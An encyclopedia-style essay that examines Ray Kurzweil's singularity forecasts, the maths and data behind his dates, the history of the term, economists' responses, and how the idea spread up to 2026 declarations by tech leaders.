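# Kurzweil's singularity thesis and how economists and technologists have answered it

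## What Kurzweil predicted

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who predicts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with far greater machine intelligence around 2045. He calls the merger the Singularity. His forecast rests mainly on the falling cost of computing. Many technologists reject it, while economists who study automation have asked narrower questions, such as how much computing adds to growth and how it affects wages.

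Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. His Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976 turned printed words into synthetic speech for blind users. He also developed a flatbed scanner, a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano, and large-vocabulary speech-recognition software. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 talk, he argued that most inventors fail because the market and the supporting technology are not ready. He had begun modeling technology trends to time his own products for this reason. He now works at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary.

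### The two dates

Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people, without seeing either. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil treats a valid pass as proof that a machine commands language and common sense as a person does. He thinks that by the time a machine passes, it will far exceed the best humans in most fields. To pass, it would have to seem less able than it is, because solving every mathematical problem instantly would show that it was not human.

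In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil described human-level machines as only the "precursor" of the Singularity. Machines with access to their own design would improve it in ever shorter cycles until they reached the Singularity, the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for any unaided human mind to follow. In 2024 he emphasized the merger of humans with machines. He predicted that nanotechnology, meaning engineering at the scale of molecules, would let people extend their brains with "virtual neurons" in the cloud, giving them millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. The two accounts are compatible because people who had merged with the machines could keep up with them.

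Kurzweil's choice of 2045 is harder to follow. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the research group AI Impacts reconstructed his arithmetic. He put the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. One year's spending would then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 alone to buy that much, and a year's purchases to have a billion times humanity's capacity. For that to happen, the computing power $1,000 buys would have to double about thirty times in perhaps thirteen years, or about once every five months. Kurzweil put the pace in 2005 at about one doubling a year, so he was counting on it to accelerate.

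Kurzweil judged the first crossing too small a change to call the singularity and the second large enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why a factor of a billion should mark the singularity, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption. The objection looks right, because the date depends on a threshold Kurzweil picked as well as on the curve he extrapolated.

### Which dates moved

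In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil described four stages of success and placed the last, at which no reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that computers can pass, between 2020 and 2070. (By 2001 he remembered the range as 2020 to 2050.) *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) narrowed the prediction to 2029. He has kept to that year ever since, including in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

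In his 2001 talk, Kurzweil said only that the Singularity would come shortly before the middle of the century. His 2005 book set the date at 2045, and in 2024 he still wrote "around 2045".

Kurzweil has been less consistent about the dates of earlier steps. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, but by 2024 he was writing of "maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s. The merger depends on nanotechnology, so delaying this step while keeping the 2045 date leaves less time for everything in between. He has sometimes been wary of giving exact years. In a 1993 column, *The virtual book revisited*, he recalled predicting that machines would match the brain's processing power by 2019, and added that he should have said 2020 "so as not to imply such precision".

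### Where the word comes from

Others had applied the word "singularity" to human history long before Kurzweil. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend the computing pioneer, soon after von Neumann's death. In it, he recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Kurzweil and others attribute the sentence to von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and he did not record which of the speakers had the idea.

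The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. His argument leaves open the important questions of how large each improvement would be and how long it would take.

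Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, connected the word "singularity" with the creation of superhuman intelligence. He had used the word in print in the 1980s, but the best-known statement of his idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA symposium in 1993. In it, Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He saw four ways to reach it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, an intimate link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

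The third of Vinge's routes is close to the merger that Kurzweil predicts, but the two men disagree about how much anyone can know about life after the Singularity. For Vinge, the Singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see, but he is more hopeful because physicists have learned a lot about the insides of black holes without visiting one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls looking past the horizon "difficult, although not impossible", and describes a civilisation whose intelligence is mostly nonbiological but still human. In it, people live as long as they want, and those who refuse enhancement have machines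 as devoted servants.

Both men are a little less firm than this contrast suggests. Vinge speculated about minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and he listed signs that the Singularity was near, including machines taking over ever higher-level jobs and "true" technological unemployment. Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. The difference still matters because, if nothing after the Singularity can be predicted, economists can study only the period leading up to it. Kurzweil makes claims about wealth, work and lifespan after the Singularity, and others can examine his reasoning.

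### Four shapes of growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value because it grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Whether a growing quantity can reach such a point depends on the shape of its growth curve, and four shapes recur in the dispute.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant. An S-curve begins like an exponential, then flattens as it approaches a limit. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that keep doubling until they cover a lake, though strictly they follow an S-curve, because the size of the lake limits their growth. He accepts that any single method of computing also reaches a limit, but argues that a new method then takes over. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to size,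 so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Every quantity in the table starts at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the S-curve starts at nearly the same growth rate but has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola at first grows only 10 percent a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.67 |
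| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | no finite value |

The hyperbola follows the rule dy/dt = y², where y is the size, t is time in decades, and dy/dt is the speed at which y grows. Starting from 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t). The size reaches 2 after half a decade, 4 after three quarters of a decade and 8 after seven eighths. The doubling times (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to one decade, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 10. The hyperbola catches up with the straight line only in year 9, and it overtakes the exponential less than four days before the decade ends.

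Exponential growth never reaches infinity at any date. It follows the rule dy/dt = ry, where r is a fixed growth rate, and starting from 1 its solution is e raised to the power rt, which is always finite. Doubling once a year for a century, for example, gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the essay in which Kurzweil set out his general theory of technological progress, gives the older example of a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and 18 million trillion on the whole board. Kurzweil claims that computing grows even faster, with the percentage growth rate itself growing exponentially, but this double exponential growth also stays finite at every date.

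Kurzweil explained the word "singularity" with the graph of 1/x, a hyperbola that goes to infinity as x approaches zero, but the exponential or double exponential growth he predicts stays finite at every date. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, with no mathematical discontinuity, and in 2024 he called the term "a metaphor" and denied that rates of change would become infinite. The rupture he has in mind is relative to the observer, because change will look vertical to a person with an unenhanced brain. The objection that nothing grows to infinity therefore doesn't refute him. But without a discontinuity, his curves have no feature that marks 2045, or any other year, as the moment of the break.

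### The economists' terms

Economists describe the same technology with a few standard measures. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and "growth" usually means growth of GDP after inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a workshop that produces $5,000 worth of goods in 100 hours of work has a labour productivity of $50 an hour.

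The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other property. Output can rise quickly while the labour share falls, in which case the owners of capital collect most of the gain.

Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's work, as accounting software can do some of a bookkeeper's. They are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as a better operating theatre makes a surgeon more valuable. Most pairs of inputs are a little of both, and the balance between computing and human labour affects almost every part of the economic argument.

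### The positions

Kurzweil holds that exponential progress in computing will lead machines to surpass human intelligence, and that people will surpass it too by merging with machines. Many of his technical critics accept his projections for hardware but doubt his other claims. According to AI Impacts, the main dispute is whether the understanding needed to write intelligent software grows as fast as hardware improves. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee describe a "second machine age" in which machines take over mental work as steam power once took over physical work, with large gains in output and painful losses for some workers. Their account does not include a merger of human and machine minds.

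The growth economist William Nordhaus asks whether statistics show the economy approaching an "economic singularity", his term for a boundary past which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. Some other growth economists expect total output to be held back by "weak links", the tasks that stay slow however fast the others become. Others think that once machines can do research, their discoveries could speed up further research enough to produce explosive growth, with world output rising by about 30 percent a year or more.

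## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing

Kurzweil argues from the falling price of computing to the pace of progress in general. He says each generation of technology supplies tools for making the next, so computing gets cheaper at an exponential rate or faster. He predicts that within a few decades, $1,000 will buy a computer with the capacity of a human brain. Once people also find the right software, he expects machines to match human intelligence and then improve themselves. The data on the price of computing are good, but the later steps rest much more on Kurzweil's reasoning than on measurement.

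### Feedback and the five paradigms

Kurzweil begins his 2001 essay setting out the law of accelerating returns with biology. The earliest cells took billions of years to evolve. Once DNA could record a successful design, later organisms built on earlier ones. The Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal body plans, then took only tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* evolved within a few hundred thousand. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of the same process. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, while the web took only a few years.

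Kurzweil attributes the growth of computing to positive feedback, in which people use the products of one stage to create the next. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he gave computer design as an example. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they designed new ones on computers that worked out many of the details, and automated factories built the machines.

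Computing also provides his best evidence. Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, meaning the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. He sorted the machines into five "paradigms", or basic methods of computing: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits, but price-performance had been rising exponentially for decades before they were invented. Kurzweil estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

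Kurzweil used this history to answer people who expect the growth to stop when Moore's law does. He agreed that Moore's law would end, and in 2001 he expected this to happen by 2019 at the latest. He argued that every paradigm follows an S-curve, levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. But the levelling off gives companies a reason to pay for research into alternatives, and a replacement is usually already in use in some small market. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until any smaller tube would no longer hold a vacuum. By then, manufacturers were putting transistors into portable radios. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips in the same way. He conceded that matter and energy set some ultimate limit on computing, but he did not expect anyone to approach it this century.

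Computing has moved from one paradigm to the next four times, and a critic who extrapolates only from the chip misses this. But a chain of S-curves need not add up to a steady exponential. Suppose each paradigm lasts twenty years and multiplies price-performance by 1,000 before it levels off. Price-performance then doubles about every two years. If the next paradigm takes forty years to deliver the same gain, it doubles only about every four. The shape of an S-curve does not determine how large the gain will be or how long it will take. Kurzweil needed a reason for the whole chain to keep its pace, and he tried to provide one with a mathematical model of the feedback.

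### The model and its misprinted solution

The model in the 2001 essay has two main quantities. V is the power of computing per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = C₁W

W = C₂∫V dt

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Together the equations give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and its growth is an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative because independent improvements multiply. If a better circuit and a better processor design each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

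An ordinary exponential has a constant doubling time, though, and his data showed the doubling time shrinking. So he added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and let it grow exponentially on its own. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, which gives

W′/W = C₁C₂N(t)

The left side is the growth rate of knowledge, and the equation makes it proportional to spending. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result is a double exponential. With N = N₀e^(kt), the solution is

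W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂N₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

The essay gives a different solution, in which W grows as (C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C₃^(C₆C₇t²), which is an exponential of t squared and not, as Kurzweil calls it, a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every decade, rather than by the same factor as a double exponential's would.

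The gap between the two formulas becomes large. Suppose computing power doubles once a year now and will double twice a year a decade from now. After forty years, the printed formula gives a pace of five doublings a year and 120 doublings in total, while the formula that the equations imply gives sixteen a year and about 216 in total. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, repeated the mistaken t² formula and the label "double exponential", although Kurzweil had by then printed a proper double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

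A harder problem is that Kurzweil's equation makes spending, N, grow on its own schedule. He wrote that people devote more resources to computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which would make N depend on V. Sandberg noticed that if spending responds to knowledge at all, the model produces a finite-time singularity, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. For example, if N is proportional to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², which gives hyperbolic growth.

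Kurzweil knew that such equations reach infinity in finite time. He rejected them in the 2005 appendix because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fitted a double exponential. His view is reasonable for the far future but a weak basis for choosing an equation. As Sandberg points out, a model that eventually reaches infinity can still describe the years before it does, until something it omits stops the growth. Kurzweil also reached the double exponential a second way, by adding a term W ln W to the growth of knowledge. He justified the term by analogy with a network, which becomes more valuable to each user as others join, but less than proportionally. If the logarithm is squared, however, the solution reaches infinity in finite time. Whether computing grows exponentially, double exponentially or to infinity in finite time therefore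 depends on how strong the feedback is, which has to be estimated from data.

### The fitted curve and the $1,000 brain

To date his milestones, Kurzweil used a curve that he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

computations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a true double exponential, so it matches his equations better than his printed solution does. It gives the following values.

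| Year | Computations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

He then estimated a brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second.

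Setting the curve equal to that figure gives the date. Since 2 × 10¹⁶ is 10 to the power 16.3, the term 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) must equal 27.3. Dividing by 6 leaves 4.55, which is 3.4 to the power 1.238. The year is therefore 1900 + 123.8, or late 2023, and Kurzweil wrote "around the year 2023". The same method reproduces his other dates, such as 2037 for a brain's worth of computing at one cent and 2049 for the capacity of ten billion brains at $1,000.

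An error in the brain estimate, which critics can easily dispute, matters less than one might expect. The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶, half the earlier figure, and still arrives at 2023, because his curve doubles in about eleven months. The appendix also says that simulating every detail of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. By the 2024 book, his estimate had fallen to 10¹⁴. In 2001 Kurzweil calculated that an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay the date by about nine years, and an underestimate by a factor of a billion by about twenty-four. This tolerance for error is one of the argument's strengths, though it assumes that doublings keep getting faster. If price-performance doubled steadily once a year, an underestimate by a factor of a billion would delay the date by thirty years.

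Kurzweil's figures also rest on a less visible assumption. He noted that from 2000 onwards they count the simple calculations that neural nets perform, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's. He estimated that this advantage was equivalent to about six years of progress.

The curve also does not produce the date 2045. It reaches 10¹⁷ computations per second for $1,000 by about 2026 and 10²⁶ in about 2049. The calculation behind 2045, as AI Impacts reconstructed it, puts those levels in the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. The 2005 book prints the same curve in its appendix, so it contains two timetables for the same trend.

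The curve can also be used to test the model behind it. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. On the curve, that growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century, or 1.2 percent a year. Together, these imply that the world spent about 30 percent as much on computing in 1900 as it did in 2000. That can't be right, because the 2005 appendix put the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year, and nobody was spending hundreds of billions on calculating machines in 1900. The most natural way to fix the model is to assume diminishing returns, so that enormous increases in spending produce only moderately faster progress. The curve can still describe the twentieth century under that assumption, but the feedback would be much weaker than in the equations.

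### Copying the brain

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that enough computing power was "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence, and in 2005 he called the software "even more critical". He saw several ways to develop this software. One was to train large neural nets, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and have computers read the world's books and journals. Another, which he found the most compelling, was to copy the design of the human brain.

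In Kurzweil's plan, researchers would begin by scanning a brain in enough detail to see its neurons and connections, perhaps by slicing a frozen one very thinly. By about 2030, he expected, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from close up. Researchers would then work out what each region computes, without having to copy every connection. Last, they would program the same methods into electronics, which he estimated to be ten million times as fast as neurons. As a working example of the middle stage, he cited the engineer Lloyd Watts's software model of a large part of the human auditory system. It could locate and identify sounds, and it used far less computation than the neurons it imitated.

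One reason for Kurzweil's optimism was the size of the genome. In an essay he selected again for *celebrating* (2020), a collection marking fifteen years of *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the genome at about 800 million bytes, or 23 million after compression. The initial design of the brain has to fit within that. A finished brain holds far more information, but he attributed the difference to random wiring that experience then prunes and strengthens. The genome's size limits how much information the design contains, but it doesn't show how long people will need to decipher it.

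The other reason was a set of exponential trends in neuroscience. According to AI Impacts, the 2005 book reports that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, and that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast. Kurzweil concluded that scientists would understand the brain well enough to write the software by the time the hardware was ready. AI Impacts observes that he never compared the two rates or converted the progress in neuroscience into years. This is a serious gap, because doubling the data about a brain does not double the understanding of it. The timetable was also tight. Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2029 but the scanning robots in about 2030, so most of the data would have had to come from cruder scans.

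### The 2024 version

*The Singularity Is Nearer* gives neural nets the role that brain scans had played. Kurzweil contrasts them with the symbolic approach, in which people write rules for a machine to follow. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways, and past some point every new rule that fixes one error is likely to create others. A neural net instead extracts patterns from examples. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural net called the Perceptron, told Kurzweil that adding more layers of units would overcome its limitations. Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea, and for decades large networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than anyone had. By Kurzweil's estimate, the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and in the mid-2010s neural nets began to excel.

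Kurzweil's main examples in 2024 were large language models, neural nets trained on enormous amounts of text. He pointed out that systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini could turn plain-language instructions into computer code, and he called their widening range of abilities encouraging steps towards general intelligence.

This is a stronger argument than the one about copying the brain. A neural net can solve a problem that nobody understands, so engineers no longer have to decipher the brain before they can match it. Kurzweil still describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most higher thinking, but the method doesn't require a brain scan. In his 2001 account, cheap computing only gave the software something to run on, while in his 2024 account it also helps to produce the software. The history of neural nets is real evidence for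 that link.

Computing capacity is still not the same as intelligence, as one of Kurzweil's own figures shows. He writes that by 2023 a virtual machine on Google's cloud could carry out about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than a thousand times his 2001 estimate for a human brain. Yet in 2024 he was still waiting for a machine to pass the Turing test. Operations of different kinds are hard to compare, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. Kurzweil also credits the recent advances to new algorithms and much larger datasets, neither of which a chart of price-performance measures.

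In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line. In 2024 he described the line as roughly straight and put the doubling time at about sixteen months, up from a year in 2001. He now uses the law of accelerating returns to mean that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This claim is easier to defend, but without accelerating doublings, any mistake about the brain or the software would delay his forecast by more years.

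### From intelligence to progress in everything

Kurzweil expects a machine that reaches human-level intelligence to surpass it quickly. A computer can copy what it has learned to every other computer, whereas a person who learns French can't transfer the skill to anyone else. In 2001 Kurzweil gave the example of speech recognition, which his team spent years teaching to one machine and other people could then download in seconds. Machines also calculate faster than neurons and remember more accurately. He asked readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use it to make themselves even more intelligent. If they worked a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

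He claimed that progress as a whole was already accelerating before any such machine existed. The rate of progress doubles every decade, he wrote, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He seems to have reached this figure by counting every year of a decade at the rate the decade ends with. The first decade then runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times, and the tenth at 1,024 times:

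10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil's related figures fit the same method. He predicted a century of progress in 25 calendar years. The sum gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and the remaining 40 in the next five years, at eight times the 2001 rate. *Ray Kurzweil*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, equates the next 90 years with 10,000 years of change and the next 100 with 20,000, which also matches the sum.

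But a rate that doubles smoothly reaches its closing level only at the end of each decade. Adding up the progress continuously gives a smaller total:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

By this count, a century of progress takes about 30 calendar years instead of 25. The correction lowers the headline figure by more than a quarter, to 14,800 years of progress in one century, but does little to weaken the argument because that would be just as astonishing.

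A bigger problem than the calculation is its unit, the "year of progress", which lacks the clear meaning of computations per second. Kurzweil measures progress by the time between paradigm shifts, so the result depends on which events are listed. Sandberg describes a list of evolutionary turning points that the forecaster Theodore Modis collected from a variety of sources. Modis found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Sandberg adds that such lists favour recent events, which are better recorded and seem more dramatic to people living soon after them. This bias alone would make history appear to accelerate.

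Kurzweil's equations don't close this gap, because W stands only for knowledge of how to build computers. The 2005 appendix says the formulas are similar for other technologies, especially those based on information, but does not derive them. He does have data for some of these technologies, and in 2024 he reported that the cost of reading a human genome had fallen by about 99.997 percent. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* raises the suspicion that he chose the trends that fit and left out technologies that broke the pattern. Even a fair selection of information technologies would be weak evidence of how fast people can build houses or test medicines.

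The example of the thousand fast scientists raises the same difficulty. Kurzweil multiplies the speed of their thinking and treats the result as the speed of their discoveries. Suppose a discovery takes a year of thought and a year of experiments that depend on cells growing or patients recovering. Scientists who think a million times faster will finish the thinking in half a minute, but they will still need a year for the experiments.

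## How the idea spread and what the word now means

Kurzweil's argument reached far more people than a theory about the price of computing normally would, partly because he gave exact years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the Singularity for 2045, so a thirty-year-old reader could hope to see it at seventy.

Kurzweil also had a simple chart, a rising line showing how much computing power a dollar had bought over 85 years. When a reporter met him in 2024 for the New York Times article *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*, he held up the chart and said it showed why the Singularity was only twenty years away. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has called Kurzweil's version of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed", according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter that is mostly critical of Kurzweil. The line is nearly straight, so a reader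 can extend it with a ruler, but it shows only the price of computing.

Kurzweil's record as an inventor made it easier to trust him. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press profile, reports that as a teenager in 1965 he appeared on the television show *I've Got a Secret* with a home-built computer that composed music. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a friend of twenty years, still cites Kurzweil's record to promote him. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (early 2026), Diamandis offered a seat at a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil to anyone who bought 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. He promoted the offer partly by saying that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. Kurzweil calculated that figure himself, and some independent estimates are much lower.

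The promise of a longer life probably did the most to make the forecast personal. Kurzweil thinks that most people alive now can reach the Singularity and its open-ended lifespans. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he said that people who are diligent about their health would get there by 2029. On that timetable, anyone who survives until 2029 has a good chance of seeing the Singularity in 2045. His dates for ageing have been less steady than his date for the Singularity. In 2009 he expected that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but it did not. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, June 2026) reported his view that ageing could stop being a one-way street "within about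 a decade".

### From a mailing list to Google

The idea had a following before Kurzweil took it up. The Extropians, futurists who hoped to escape ageing and other human limits through technology, started a magazine in 1988 and later an email list, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was active as a graduate student. Novelists borrowed the Singularity from Vinge so often that in 2006 one of them, Charles Stross, called it "the turd in the punchbowl of near-future SF", because every writer had to deal with it.

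Kurzweil brought the idea to the general public. According to the 2001 profile, his 1999 bestseller, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, revived a long-dormant debate about machine intelligence. The computer scientist Bill Joy's alarmed response in *Wired* in 2000 drew more attention to it. *The Singularity Is Near*, announced in the profile for 2002, came out in 2005 and also became a bestseller. *Rolling Stone* interviewed Kurzweil in 2009, and *Time* made the Singularity a cover story in 2011.

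By then he also had support from the technology industry. In 2008 he and Diamandis founded Singularity University with funding from Google, Autodesk and other Silicon Valley firms. Entrepreneurs and technologists meet there to discuss how to use fast-improving technologies. In 2012 Google hired him as a director of engineering. Larry Page, Google's cofounder and chief executive at the time, invited him personally, and Diamandis says he introduced the two men.

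Kurzweil's influence on the founders of today's AI companies is harder to establish. Bill Gates called him the best at predicting the future of AI, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that such ideas are "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many of the most influential technologists. Google's money and job offer are firmer evidence than praise, but they concern only Google. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, titled a 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity". Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Altman and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs the rival company xAI, have both said that people will eventually need to merge with computers. That is Kurzweil's most distinctive idea, though they could have met it elsewhere.

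Other founders cite different sources. Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes Vinge. In an interview at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind recalled reading science fiction, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and biographies of Turing and Feynman as a teenager. The founders clearly know the idea of a singularity, but many may have got it from novels or the Extropians' circle rather than from Kurzweil.

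### The religious reading

Critics call the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds". In the rapture that some Christians expect, believers rise suddenly to heaven and escape death. Kurzweil also expects people to escape death, along with disease and poverty, and to exchange their bodies for better ones. "I've made an issue of overcoming death," he told *Rolling Stone*. He hopes to bring back the dead, including his father, who died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father to create a program he can talk to.

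The thesis's resemblance to religious prophecy helps explain both its appeal and the scorn it attracts. Kurzweil offers people who are grieving or afraid of dying an old religious hope and an engineering plan for achieving it. He looks like another prophet to those who remember earlier ones and the dates they set. Some of the idea's supporters noticed the resemblance themselves. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he considered objective evidence of a singularity. Max More, a founder of the Extropians, said in 1994 that the need for transcendence was "deeply built into humanity".

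A person's motive for a belief does not settle whether it is true, so Kurzweil's grief for his father does not show that his forecasts are wrong. It is a reason to look closely at how he chose his evidence, because people are often lenient with data that support what they want, but the forecasts must then be judged on the evidence. The comparison with religion is also imperfect. Kurzweil describes no day of judgement, since in his account people who refuse enhancement live well too, and many of his forecasts concern prices and abilities that other people can measure.

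### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several of the best-known people in technology said that the singularity had begun or nearly had, but they used the word in different ways. Kahn collected their statements for *Fortune* in November.

Kahn reports that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Their letter of 19 August is a little more modest. "We decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity," Stripe (2026) wrote, calling the term "fuzzy" and distinguishing its own use from "millenarian forecasts". The company meant a sharp upward turn in long-run trends, especially the creation of new firms. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for forming companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups were up 50 percent on the year before. *The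 silicon god delusion*, a commentary on the letter, said a chief executive who talked like this would once have brought "the priest and the doctor running".

The claim being mocked is an ordinary one. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, in which the number of one-person firms had risen 20 percent since 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. Economists can study this change in how people start businesses without a theory of superhuman minds. Stripe does invite investors to imagine a "quadrillion-dollar world", with an economy nearly ten times the size of today's, but it gives no date. Growing tenfold takes about 78 years at 3 percent a year and about nine years at 30 percent, so the figure fits either ordinary or explosive growth.

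In January, Musk said on a podcast with Diamandis, "We have entered the technological singularity." LaPresse (2026) reported that he called it a point of no return, like an event horizon. Kurzweil uses the same comparison to mean that outsiders cannot see past the horizon, while Musk means that nothing can come back after crossing it. A traveller could cross the horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing anything, so Musk's version is very hard to check. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the month he was describing "the very early stages of the singularity" in response to a social network for AI agents. In July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity."

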